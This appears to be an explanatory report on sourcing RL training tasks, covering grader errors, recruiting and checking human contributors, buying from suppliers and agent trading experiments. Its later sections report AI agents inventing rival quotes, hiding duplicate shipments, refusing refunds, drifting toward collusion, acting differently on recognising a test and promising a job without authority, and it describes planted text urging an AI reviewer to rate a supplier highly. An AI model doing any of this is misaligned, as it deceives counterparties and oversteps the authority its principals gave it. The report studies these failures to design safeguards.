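Suppose one model writes the Lyon task, its reference solution and its grader, while copies of that model attempt the task and check it for faults. The model misses the clause that allows wine at dinner with a client, and so do its copies. The reference solution passes because the grader contains the same mistake, and a second copy working independently reaches the same answer. Some attempts fail for other reasons, so the pass rate looks normal. The task passes every check the agents can run, but training on it teaches the model the wrong policy.

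More checking by the same model helps little in this situation. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of faults get past both. If they miss the same faults, 10% still get through, and the reviewers' agreement makes people overconfident. Models from different companies may share fewer blind spots, though they learn from much of the same public text.

The Remote Labor Index's AI judge agreed with people on the older models but not on the newer ones. In reinforcement learning, the model changes throughout training, so a judge that agreed with people at the start may not agree with them a week later. Training would also reward whatever fools the judge. The index only scored finished work, so the judge's mistake about the bathroom picture just inflated a score. In training, the same mistake would have taught the model to fake pictures. A developer that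 uses such a judge would need people to score new samples as training goes on.

A good reply to this worry is that many graders need little judgement. A program can run the model's code, or add up the lines of a claim, and get the same answer whichever model wrote it. Independent solutions can expose a bad test. If several programmers had solved the SWE-bench problems from the descriptions alone, their fixes would have failed the tests that require a name the descriptions don't mention, and someone would have asked why. Hidden tests make cheating harder, because a model can't tailor its answer to a test it hasn't seen.

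Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in it. Epoch AI uses Lean to check solutions to a newer set of 68 problems, so no judge has to decide whether an argument is convincing. Someone still has to translate each problem into Lean correctly, because a valid proof of a mistranslated problem would also pass. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already translated 50 of the problems, and Epoch AI directed an AI to translate the other 18. Those translations passed an initial review, but Epoch AI's staff aren't Lean experts and warn that they may contain errors.

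The coding sets have the same weakness. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro both had running code, reference solutions and hidden tests, yet a sixth to a third of their tasks were faulty. These methods check that the parts of a task agree with one another. Checking that the task requires the right thing takes a person, or at least a source that the model didn't write, such as the company's expense policy.

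Developers can also limit how much of the reward depends on a model's judgment. If a program must accept a late expense claim before the judge model's score for the accompanying note counts, a persuasive note can't earn a reward for a claim with the wrong total.

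## Recruiting and supervising human contributors

Developers pay people for knowledge gained on the job because much of it has never been written down. For example, an accountant who has handled client dinners would notice that the Lyon task wrongly penalises Dana for claiming wine. Developers also need people to attempt tasks without seeing the reference solution, and to judge work that no program can score.

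AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what makes a good financial analysis or advertisement, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 about people who train AI. One of them, a writer the article calls Katya, joined several hundred others on a project run by Mercor, a data-labour firm. They made up questions a chatbot's users might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it.

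### Describing the work and finding people

An agent can use the model's failures to decide what experience a job advertisement should ask for. If the model mishandles mileage and German hotel invoices, the advertisement should ask for people who have audited both. A request for "accountants with five years' experience" will bring in people who have never seen a travel claim. Someone in the field should read the advertisement before it goes out, in case the agent has asked for a certificate that no working auditor holds.

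Task writers may need more than knowledge of the subject. A researcher at a younger AI developer told Barber and Denain that a very heavy user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can be better than an AI researcher at finding the limits of current models. Another said that product sense matters because task writers need to know how people use the tools.

Mercor finds many of its contributors through LinkedIn. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a Wall Street Journal article from January 2026, says a $250 referral bonus has contributed to a flood of advertisements and to mistaken suspicions that the company is a scam. One applicant, Katya, suspected a scam and closed the page when it asked her to turn on her camera. She applied weeks later, still unemployed, after Mercor invited her.

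Rates vary with the speciality. A dermatologist can earn up to $250 an hour and a poet up to $150, while Mercor's job advertisement *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers $50 to $60. By Mercor's own count, about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, but it is unclear how many of them could audit a travel claim. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the workforce as a mixture of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. The accountants best suited to the expense project may be too busy with their own practices to answer the advertisement.

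### What experiments show about AI interviewers

Applicants for Mercor's generalist job submit a résumé, talk to an AI interviewer for three minutes and complete a short paid assessment. One applicant, Katya, spoke to a male voice called Melvin, which asked specific questions about her résumé.

The largest experiment on automated interviewing involved applicants for call-centre jobs rather than AI development work. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits call-centre staff in the Philippines. PSG received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs between March and June 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 eligible applications to an AI voice agent and 13,557 to a human recruiter, and gave the remaining 13,396 applicants a choice. The voice agent identified itself as an AI and used the recruiters'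 own interview guide. A human recruiter reviewed every applicant's interview and standardised test, then decided whether to make an offer.

| Outcome, as a share of all applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

The last row is easy to misread. The AI interviews led to more offers and more people starting work, but those who started were no more likely to still be there a month later. About 82% stayed in each group (626 of 763 after human interviews and 2,172 of 2,653 after AI interviews).

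Jabarian and Henkel think the AI collected more useful information. Its interviews covered a median of nine topics, compared with five for the human recruiters. But recruiters knew when they were marking an AI's interview, and the other interviews they marked were their own, so some of the difference in offers could come from how they marked. A simple drop in standards looks unlikely, because a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), reports no decline in the productivity of those hired. PSG had no role in the analysis, though Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended.

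The AI interviewer also had practical problems. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical faults affected 7% of interviews. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as their own, which offsets part of the time saved. Given a choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI, but those who did had lower test scores than those who picked a person.

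*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) covers hiring that is closer to specialist work. It reports two experiments at micro1, an online recruitment platform where two of the researchers work. The platform's AI interviewer generates a list of skills from the employer's job description, questions candidates for 30 to 40 minutes, and rates them on each skill.

In the first experiment, 1,108 of 4,323 applicants for four technical jobs completed the interview. Some recruiters saw the AI's report along with the résumés, while others saw only the résumés and a score based on them. Hiring managers then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which recruiters had chosen them. They passed 46% of the candidates whose recruiters had seen the report, compared with 29% of the others. The second experiment, with 34,493 applicants for one junior programming job, found a difference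 of 20 points. But only 35 people from each group were shortlisted, so chance could plausibly explain that result.

The interviews also helped check résumés. In the second experiment, about 21% of the people who completed an interview had listed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. An outside developer reviewed 60 of the interviews and agreed with the AI 96% of the time about whether a candidate had shown any proficiency. In all seven disagreements, the AI was more lenient.

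### How far these results apply to experts

Both experiments concerned junior jobs, and neither recruited people to write training tasks. A telephone interview in English closely resembles call-centre work, but an accountant can talk fluently about expense policy and still write an ambiguous task. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, warns that an interview can reward a style of communication unrelated to the job. According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian thinks current voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best.

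Aka and colleagues also expect smaller gains for senior and specialist jobs. Using older data from 183 roles, they measured how well a statistical model predicted who would pass the final interview, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the AI's ratings raised the score from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior candidates, but only from 0.78 to 0.86 for everyone else, because experienced people's résumés already contain more useful information.

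The bigger risk for expert recruitment may be that good candidates refuse to take part. About 75% of the people invited to micro1's interview never completed it. A company with 34,000 applicants can tolerate that, but one looking for forty people who understand German hotel invoices may not be able to. In a field experiment by Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) with over 3,000 applicants, the share who continued fell by about 53% when they had to record an interview for an AI to assess. Aka and colleagues, who cite this result, report that the requirement especially put off women and the most qualified applicants. They estimate that in their own second experiment, applicants spent about 53 hours on interviews for every hour that recruiters saved.

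A short paid trial is probably a better way to choose accountants. The developer could ask each candidate to solve one expense task without seeing the answer, find a planted fault in another and write a third. A program can mark the first, and an agent can check whether the candidate found the fault, but an experienced accountant has to judge the third. After a month, the developer could compare the candidates' interview scores with the share of their tasks that passed review, and drop the interview if the two were unrelated.

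### Instructing people and checking their work

Mercor used software to interview applicants, but people ran the projects Katya worked on. She joined the first through a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The online introduction to her next project began on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract. *I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person account of grading chatbot answers, describes a 22-year-old project manager who oversaw about ten team leaders and data managers, and a daily video call for questions.

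An agent could answer many of those questions from the written instructions. It could also notice when contributors interpret a rule differently. Suppose eight of the 30 accountants on the expense project let Dana claim wine at a client dinner and the other 22 don't. An agent can find the disagreement by comparing their answers, but it shouldn't settle it by majority vote, because the eight are right. Once a finance manager confirms the rule, the agent can find every task that breaks it and send those tasks back to their writers.

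Assigning work is also easy to automate. A program can send mileage tasks to the people who have done them well, make sure nobody reviews their own work, and hide the reference solution from anyone doing a blind solve.

Reviewing is harder because a small sample reveals little. If a share f of a contributor's tasks is faulty, and a reviewer who never misses a fault checks n of them at random,

chance of finding at least one fault = 1 − (1 − f)^n

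If 10% of tasks are faulty, a reviewer who checks five has only a 41% chance of finding a fault. Reaching 90% takes 22 tasks, which is a lot when each one took hours to write. An agent can save time by checking every task for definite errors, such as wrong totals, and sending suspicious tasks to the reviewer. The reviewer should also read some of the tasks the agent didn't flag, because the agent can miss violations of a rule it has misunderstood.

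### Contributors who submit a model's work

The neolab researcher who worried that contractors were just using LLMs also told Barber and Denain that motivating them and controlling quality is "the grunt work". Mercor requires its contributors to install time-tracking software. A company spokeswoman told Mint that the software makes sure people are working during the hours they bill and aren't using AI to critique AI. She said some had been caught doing the latter, but Mint doesn't report how many. The software can't catch every case, since a contributor could read a chatbot's answer from a phone.

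An accountant who has a chatbot write the Lyon task wastes the developer's fee and may also pass on the mistake that the developer hired accountants to correct. A blind solve also loses its value if the solver secretly uses the model that wrote the task.

Programs that estimate whether a model wrote a text need very low false-alarm rates to be useful for checking contributors' work. Suppose contributors submit 500 tasks and a chatbot wrote 50 of them. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag 45 chatbot-written tasks and 45 human-written ones. Half of the accusations would be false, and an innocent contributor could lose the job. These rates are invented, and a developer would have to measure its own detector on tasks that people wrote under supervision.

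Treating a flag as a reason to look further is safer. A reviewer can call the accountant and ask why the task caps the hotel bill at €140. The developer can also include tasks on which the popular chatbots all make the same odd mistake, and see which contributors repeat it. One repeated mistake proves little, but five from the same person would be hard to explain without chatbot use.

Interviewers can also check for outside help. Mercor says it makes a small percentage of applicants share their screens, and micro1's report includes an automated score for signs of cheating during the interview.

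A complete ban on chatbots would be awkward because heavy chatbot users are often good at finding tasks that models fail. The expense developer could let accountants use a model to invent receipts or test a draft, but not to write the reference solution or do a blind solve. It would need to keep the rules short and explain them before work starts.

### Paying people and letting them go

According to its advertisement for generalists, Mercor pays contributors weekly, by the hour, and reserves the right to end projects early. An agent can match hours to finished tasks and prepare the payments. Hourly pay gives people a reason to work slowly, though, and a fixed price per task gives them a reason to hurry or use a chatbot. A bonus for tasks that pass review avoids some of these problems, provided the reviewers judge the work correctly.

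Platforms also judge workers by metrics. In The Verge, the journalist Josh Dzieza writes that workers have to satisfy each platform's "mysterious recipe of productivity metrics". Workers who can't see the criteria will find it hard to improve. Metrics can also be misleading. If the grader misapplies the alcohol rule, the accountant who knows the rule best will have the most rejected tasks. An agent can compile the record, but a person should hear the accountant's side before deciding whether to dismiss them.

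Good contributors can lose their work without warning too. Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. She was saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat. She accepted the next offer and worked until she had to sleep, according to 凤凰网. Tired people make mistakes, and an expert with other options may not come back after a sudden cancellation, so a developer that wants careful work has a practical reason to promise a minimum number of hours.

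### Agents that deal with workers directly

Mercor has used AI in a contract dispute as well as in interviews. Laura Kittel, an academic, read her contract as giving an unnamed client free rights to her existing and future papers. When she tried to change it, Melvin, here acting as an AI assistant, emailed her that nobody could amend the contract and that she was free to decline. Kittel felt that the process had taken away much of her dignity. Mercor told the newspaper that the terms cover only material that a worker chooses to use on a project. A manager could have explained that to Kittel directly, or added a sentence to the contract.

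An agent that conducts interviews and refuses changes to a contract is still some way from hiring people independently. In the PSG experiment, recruiters made every offer. An agent with the authority to hire could make expensive mistakes. If it were told to get 500 expense tasks by Friday, it might sign up forty accountants and give them instructions that contain the wrong rule about alcohol. The developer would have to pay them for their hours even if it threw every task away. The developer could reduce the risk by capping the number of contracts the agent may offer, approving the instructions first, and giving every contributor the name of a person who can overrule the agent.

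### Using other employers' material

Contributors learned much of what they know at work, so it is hard to separate their own expertise from their employers' secrets. Mercor tells applicants that the generalist job involves no access to confidential information from any employer, client or institution, but a contributor could still supply some.

If one of the accountants explains that auditors usually want proof of payment when a hotel invoice is missing, she is sharing ordinary professional knowledge. Uploading fifty of last year's claims from her employer is different, even if she removes the names, because the employer probably owns them and her colleagues never agreed to it. Rebuilding a memorable claim from memory falls somewhere in between, because the details can identify someone even after she changes the name, as they would if only one director ever took a helicopter to Lyon.

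An agent can search submissions for names, card numbers, company letterheads and a document's original author, but it can't reliably tell whether people who worked at a company would recognise it in a made-up story. The simplest protection is to supply invented receipts and policies, so contributors don't need to bring their own, and to have a lawyer look at anything that seems to come from a real company. A contract that grants the developer rights to submitted material helps only if the contributor had those rights to give.

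Secrecy about the customer also makes conflicts of interest harder to spot. Katya's managers referred to the company whose AI she was training only as "the client", and nobody told her what the project was for. An accountant in the same position couldn't check whether her main employer competes with the client or forbids her to work for it. Developers have reasons to hide their plans, but they could let contributors list the companies they can't work for and use a program to exclude them from those companies' projects.

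Users whose conversations contributors read may not have given meaningful consent either. Katya's second project involved assessing real conversations, many of them apparently from users in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. *I Work in Hollywood* describes grading answers to people who asked whether they were lovable, and questions whether they knew they had agreed to share such things as training data. An agent can remove names before a contractor sees a conversation, but a detailed account of someone's marriage may still identify them. The developer has to decide whether the user's agreement covers showing the conversation to a stranger.

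## Choosing, negotiating with and paying suppliers

A developer can buy finished tasks from a company that already manages experts, such as accountants, instead of managing them itself. An agent can do most of the paperwork, from describing the order to matching the last invoice. Bargaining, signing and paying are riskier because a mistake costs money immediately and the other side may profit from it.

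### What suppliers charge

Barber and Denain collected these prices for their January 2026 study.

| Purchase | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | Mostly $200 to $2,000; in rare cases $20,000, for complex software engineering |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract with one supplier | Often six to seven figures per quarter |
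| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Several interviewees agreed on the range for tasks, and two founders independently gave the premium for exclusive rights, but the $300,000 figure comes from one person. The price of a website copy comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by its analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026), describes such copies as one-time purchases that developers reuse for later models, and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds. The market was growing quickly in January, so prices may have changed a good deal since.

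Suppose the expense-report developer pays $100,000 for a copy of an accounting product and $1,000 each for 300 tasks. The tasks cost three times as much as the software and stop being useful sooner, because many of them may be too easy for the next model. Exclusive rights to the tasks would raise their price from $300,000 to between $1.2 million and $1.5 million. These rights would keep the developer's rivals from training on the same tasks, but the supplier's staff could still use what they learned on the job when working for the next customer.

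The large developers buy in different ways. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, often as their first customer, and wants many suppliers so that competition lowers prices. To manage them, it has apparently set up a platform and requires most of them to build on specified software frameworks. They think OpenAI buys from fewer suppliers but spends more, and is building its own team to avoid paying suppliers' margins. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams do much of the buying. These are outsiders' impressions. Standard frameworks like those Anthropic apparently requires would also make purchases easier to hand to an agent, since every delivery could go through the same checks.

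### From specification to contract

A purchase begins with a specification, which an agent can draft from the model's failures. For example, it might ask for 200 travel-expense tasks, with a third of the receipts in languages other than English and no documents from real companies. The specification can also state how hard the tasks should be, but the supplier can't measure the pass rate of an unreleased model, so the developer has to run the tasks itself or name a public model as a stand-in. A precise specification leads to better tasks but gives the supplier more information about the next product, so someone who knows the company's plans should decide how much to reveal.

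The next step is to search for suppliers. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that have started selling environments, almost all of them with fewer than 20 employees and at most three main customers. An agent can list them in minutes, but it will find few past customers to ask about quality, and a company that small may close before a long contract ends. The agent should also look up who owns each one. After Meta absorbed most of Scale AI, several laboratories largely stopped buying from Scale because they didn't want Meta to see what data they were requesting. A person has to decide whether a connection like that rules a supplier out.

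The developer can then pay two or three suppliers for a trial batch of, say, 20 tasks each. An agent can run the tasks, count the passes and compare the results. But the sample is small, so if 10% of a supplier's tasks are faulty, it will still deliver a faultless batch about 12% of the time. A supplier may also put its best people on the trial and others on the main order.

Price comparisons should include the computing spent on training, about $2,400 per task by Mechanize's estimate. Then

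cost per sound task = (price + computing) ÷ (1 − share of tasks that are faulty)

A supplier that charges $600 per task, with 30% of tasks faulty, can be more expensive than one that charges $1,000, with 5% faulty. If computing adds $2,400 per task, each sound task costs ($600 + $2,400) ÷ 0.70, or about $4,290, from the first supplier and ($1,000 + $2,400) ÷ 0.95, or about $3,580, from the second. An agent told to get the lowest price would choose the wrong supplier. Mechanize sells environments, so a high estimate of computing costs helps its case for expensive tasks. If computing cost only $500 per task, sound tasks from the two suppliers would cost almost the same.

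An agent can prepare for the negotiation by collecting rival quotes and working out what each concession is worth. A person should set the highest acceptable price and decide whether to pay for exclusive rights. The most useful contract clause for the developer is probably one that defines a faulty task, sets a deadline for rejecting it and requires the supplier to replace it. An agent can compare the supplier's draft with the company's usual terms and point out the differences. A lawyer should read the clauses on ownership and confidentiality, and an employee with the authority to spend the money should sign.

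### Checking the delivery and paying for it

Suppose the developer orders 1,000 tasks at $1,000 each and a fifth of them are faulty. The developer wastes $200,000 buying the 200 faulty tasks and, by Mechanize's estimate, another $480,000 training on them. The actual loss could be smaller if the developer drops unsolvable tasks early, or larger if lenient graders reinforce bad behavior that costs extra to correct.

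An agent can run the reference solutions and graders for all 1,000 tasks. People who know the subject then need to check a random sample for faults the agent can't recognise. The developer should draw the sample after delivery, so the supplier can't give those tasks special care. A sample of 50 will contain at least one faulty task about 64% of the time if 2% of the batch is faulty, and almost always if 20% is.

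Rejecting a batch because of a single fault would be harsh, since even a good supplier makes a few mistakes. The last column of the table shows what happens if the developer accepts any batch with at most two faults in the sample.

| Faulty tasks in the batch | Chance of finding at least one in 50 | Chance that the developer accepts the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 64% | 92% |
| 5% | 92% | 54% |
| 10% | 99% | 11% |
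| 20% | Almost 100% | 0.1% |

The rule stops very bad batches, but more than half of batches with 5% faults get through, each with about 50 faulty tasks. These figures assume that reviewers catch every fault. If they miss half, the chance of finding a fault in a batch with 2% faults drops from 64% to 39%. A larger sample is affordable. If an accountant takes an hour to review a task and charges $150, checking 50 tasks costs $7,500, just over 1% of the $680,000 that a bad batch would waste.

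After the check, an agent can match the invoice to the accepted tasks and prepare the payment. An employee should call the supplier on a number already on file before approving a first payment or any change of bank details, because fraudsters often send fake notices that a supplier has changed banks. The developer can also hold back part of the price until it has used the tasks in training, because some of the remaining faults will show up then.

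If the developer rejects 40 tasks, the supplier may reply that they are difficult rather than broken. An agent can gather the evidence, such as the policy clause that a reference solution contradicts or the record of an expert's attempt to solve the task without seeing the reference solution. A person should decide how hard to press the claim, because the developer may have no other source of tasks on German hotel invoices, and a supplier that feels cheated may give the developer's next order low priority.

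### Experiments with agents that buy and sell

The closest experiments to this job involve agents trading snacks and second-hand goods. One is *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run small businesses. The agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It searches for wholesalers, bargains with them by email, orders stock and sets prices. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to switch the goods, deliveries arrive late, and even trusted suppliers can go out of business. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the agent's score is its bank balance at the end.

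In the first phase of Project Vend, run by Anthropic and Andon Labs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. The software developer Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes some of its instructions, which told it to buy popular products from wholesalers and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The shop lost money. For the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It also gave Claudius better software for tracking customers and stock, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a second agent, Seymour Cash, as its chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

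Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested negotiation between agents. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and then agents spent a week trading on their behalf in Slack with no human involvement. In the round that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

These experiments provide little evidence about whether an agent can judge the quality of training tasks, because a can of cola is the same whoever sells it and the employees' agents weren't responsible for inspecting what they bought. They provide better evidence about bargaining, honesty, resistance to manipulation, record-keeping and respect for limits. An agent that is good at one of these can be bad at another.

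### Getting a good price

*Project Deal* gives the clearest measurement of bargaining. In two of its four parallel rounds, Anthropic randomly assigned each employee either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Across the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four rounds, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each difference was 12 or 13% of the average price, which was about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65 in one round, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another.

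People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 was fair, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 employees who had Haiku in one mixed round and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results of the Haiku round. A developer therefore can't judge its agent's purchases by how satisfied its staff are. It could instead ask a second supplier to price the same specification, or compare the agent's result with what an experienced buyer gets on a similar order.

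Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the sellers' initial asking prices. The experiment had only 69 volunteers, all of them colleagues, so it could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result suggests that a developer should seek a better model and better information about prices before writing tougher instructions.

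The vending simulation also rewards bargaining, though stock and pricing decisions affect its scores too. These are the averages of six runs per model in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), with notes on how the models treated suppliers.

| Model | Balance after a year | Conduct towards suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied about a rival quote and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
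| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival quotes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied about a rival quote and hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented rival quotes and past prices |

Even the best of these results is far below what a good human strategy might earn. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate of roughly $63,000 a year, about four times Astra's result, though no human player actually scored this. The most expensive model also may not be worth its price. A simulated year costs $810 in model fees with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, so Astra leads by less than $400 after fees.

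*AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, a later model, did worse because it recognised the simulation and remembered details from the paper about it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy or a customer's complaint as a possible trap. It placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came twelfth. Its suspicions were partly correct, since the simulation does include dishonest suppliers. But a score from a model that has recognised the test is a poor guide to how it would treat a real supplier.

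### Lying to suppliers

Bargainers exaggerate and models misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up deliberately. By this standard, Claude Opus 5.5 lied in several ways. In one run, it multiplied the prices it was paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. In another, it was paying $1.35 per soda and its supplier had refused its request for $1.00. Opus then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price.

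A trick like that saves money once but could cost a developer much more, because the market for environments is small, suppliers hire from one another, and the developer will probably want to buy again. A supplier that relied on an invented quote may also have a legal claim in some circumstances. Astra earned the most of the five without lying, so a developer needn't accept dishonesty to get a good negotiator.

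An agent that knows the rules may still act dishonestly. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices with its competitors could violate the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, but later moved towards a similar arrangement. Over six competitive games, Opus 5 refunded its customers a total of $8.54, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still came first. At one point Opus 5 worked out that it could ignore refund requests without a clear penalty. Andon Labs report that Opus 5's successor considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, but went on lying to suppliers and refusing refunds. Developers have to test each new model again for each kind of misconduct.

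The simulation's instructions tell agents that only their final balance counts, which may encourage some of this behaviour. A developer can give its buying agent different goals, such as getting a fair price and keeping the supplier willing to sell to it again. The developer can also use a program to compare every price in an outgoing email with the quotes on file, and hold back any message that mentions a quote nobody sent.

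### Resisting pressure and false claims

Suppliers can deceive agents too. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs' finding that GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much. It bought soda at $2.40 a can, and in one case it paid a supplier before receiving an order specification, only for the supplier to turn out to have gone out of business. A developer's agent would make a similar mistake if it paid in full for 1,000 tasks after seeing only the trial batch.

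In Project Vend, people deceived the agent, Claudius, mostly for fun. During a vote on a name for the chief-executive agent, one employee told Claudius that their entire part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague called Mihir had suggested. Claudius believed this without evidence, then confused the name with the job and announced that Mihir was the new chief executive. Journalists at the Wall Street Journal later tried the shop in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the agent started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

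Anthropic suspect that training models to be helpful caused many of these problems, because the agents behaved like a friend who wants to be nice. The agents in the vending simulation, which lied and refused refunds, showed less of this weakness. They were mostly newer models, had other instructions and faced no real people, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered. A salesperson at a data supplier would certainly exploit a buyer's eagerness to please, and could easily do so with an email that thanks the agent for its flexibility and says the agent's manager has already accepted the higher price.

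Putting a second agent, Seymour Cash, in charge of Claudius didn't help much. Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, while refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. Fixed procedures worked better. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to look up the price and delivery time before answering, and its quotes became higher and more realistic. A developer could similarly require its agent to look up any claimed approval in the company's own records before acting on it.

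*Project Deal* didn't test how agents handle attacks, because the employees had no reason to attack one another's agents. Anthropic warns that in real markets people may plant instructions that make an agent act against its owner. A buyer of training data is especially exposed because it has to open files from strangers. A sample task could include a line telling any AI reviewer to rate the supplier highly. The agent that reads samples should therefore have no access to the budget or the contracts.

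### Keeping track of orders

In *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), the first version of the simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. In those runs, agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in irrelevant loops from which they rarely recovered. These failures had no clear link to when the model's context window, the text it can take in at once, filled up, so a bigger window alone probably wouldn't have prevented them.

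Andon Labs added better note and reminder tools to the second version and reports that the best models there keep using their tools at a steady rate all year. In Project Vend, too, Claudius got a customer database and a stock list that always showed what it had paid for each item, which made it less likely to sell at a loss.

An agent's own notes can preserve bad decisions as well as good ones. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments, which turned one dishonest choice into a policy for the rest of the run. When an agent buys training data, a similar problem could start with an innocent mistake. Suppose a supplier delivers 1,000 tasks and replaces 30 rejected ones, but the agent records the replacements as an extra order and pays for 1,030 tasks. A separate ledger that numbers each task and allows only one payment for it would prevent this, even if the agent's notes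 were wrong.

### Staying within authority

Claudius could compare suppliers but had no way to pay them, so it had to ask a person before every purchase. Anthropic deliberately kept this restriction in the second phase, but it applied only to payments, and Claudius could still make promises. When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It backed down only after a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone. Claudius and Seymour Cash were also ready to agree a price for onions to be delivered in January, until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. If a developer controls only its agent's payments, the agent can still commit it to a purchase, because an email promising to buy 500 tasks can create an obligation before any money moves.

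In *Project Deal* the agents could commit their owners to deals, and one bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. That error was harmless, but a developer's agent could similarly buy a dataset that another of the developer's teams already has. The company behind the project said it doesn't recommend running agents without human approval outside an experiment.

Agents with even more freedom have so far produced some unimpressive businesses. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems think up their own companies and try to make a profit in the real world. One company, Same Day Funeral Programs, is listed with two sales and a loss of $503. New businesses often lose money at first, so such losses may not last, but they are a reason to start agents with small budgets.

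An agent that buys training tasks could be allowed to order trial batches of up to $5,000 from approved suppliers, and to negotiate larger orders but not accept them. The limit should apply to total spending as well as to each order, or the agent could place twenty small orders in a day. The payment system should enforce the limit, since an instruction in the prompt can drop out of the agent's context.

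### When an agent agrees to terms

Older law on automated contracts partly covers AI models that trade on people's behalf, although lawmakers have written few rules specifically for them and Anthropic write that legal frameworks for them don't exist yet. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under its section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. The parties to that contract are the companies that use the agents. A developer would therefore struggle to escape an order merely because no employee read it.

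In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal held that a cryptocurrency exchange, Quoine, was bound by automated trades made after a technical fault there and had no right to cancel them. The trades had gone through at about 250 times the market rate, in favour of B2C2, a trading firm, and Quoine had cancelled them the next day. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the majority looked at what the firm's programmer had known, because the program only followed the rules he had written.

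That reasoning is harder to apply to a language model, since nobody writes down in advance what it will offer. A Singaporean judgment also doesn't bind courts elsewhere. If a developer's agent mistakenly offered $10,000 per task instead of $1,000, a court might ask whether the supplier knew or should have known about the error, and the answer would depend on the country's law and the facts.

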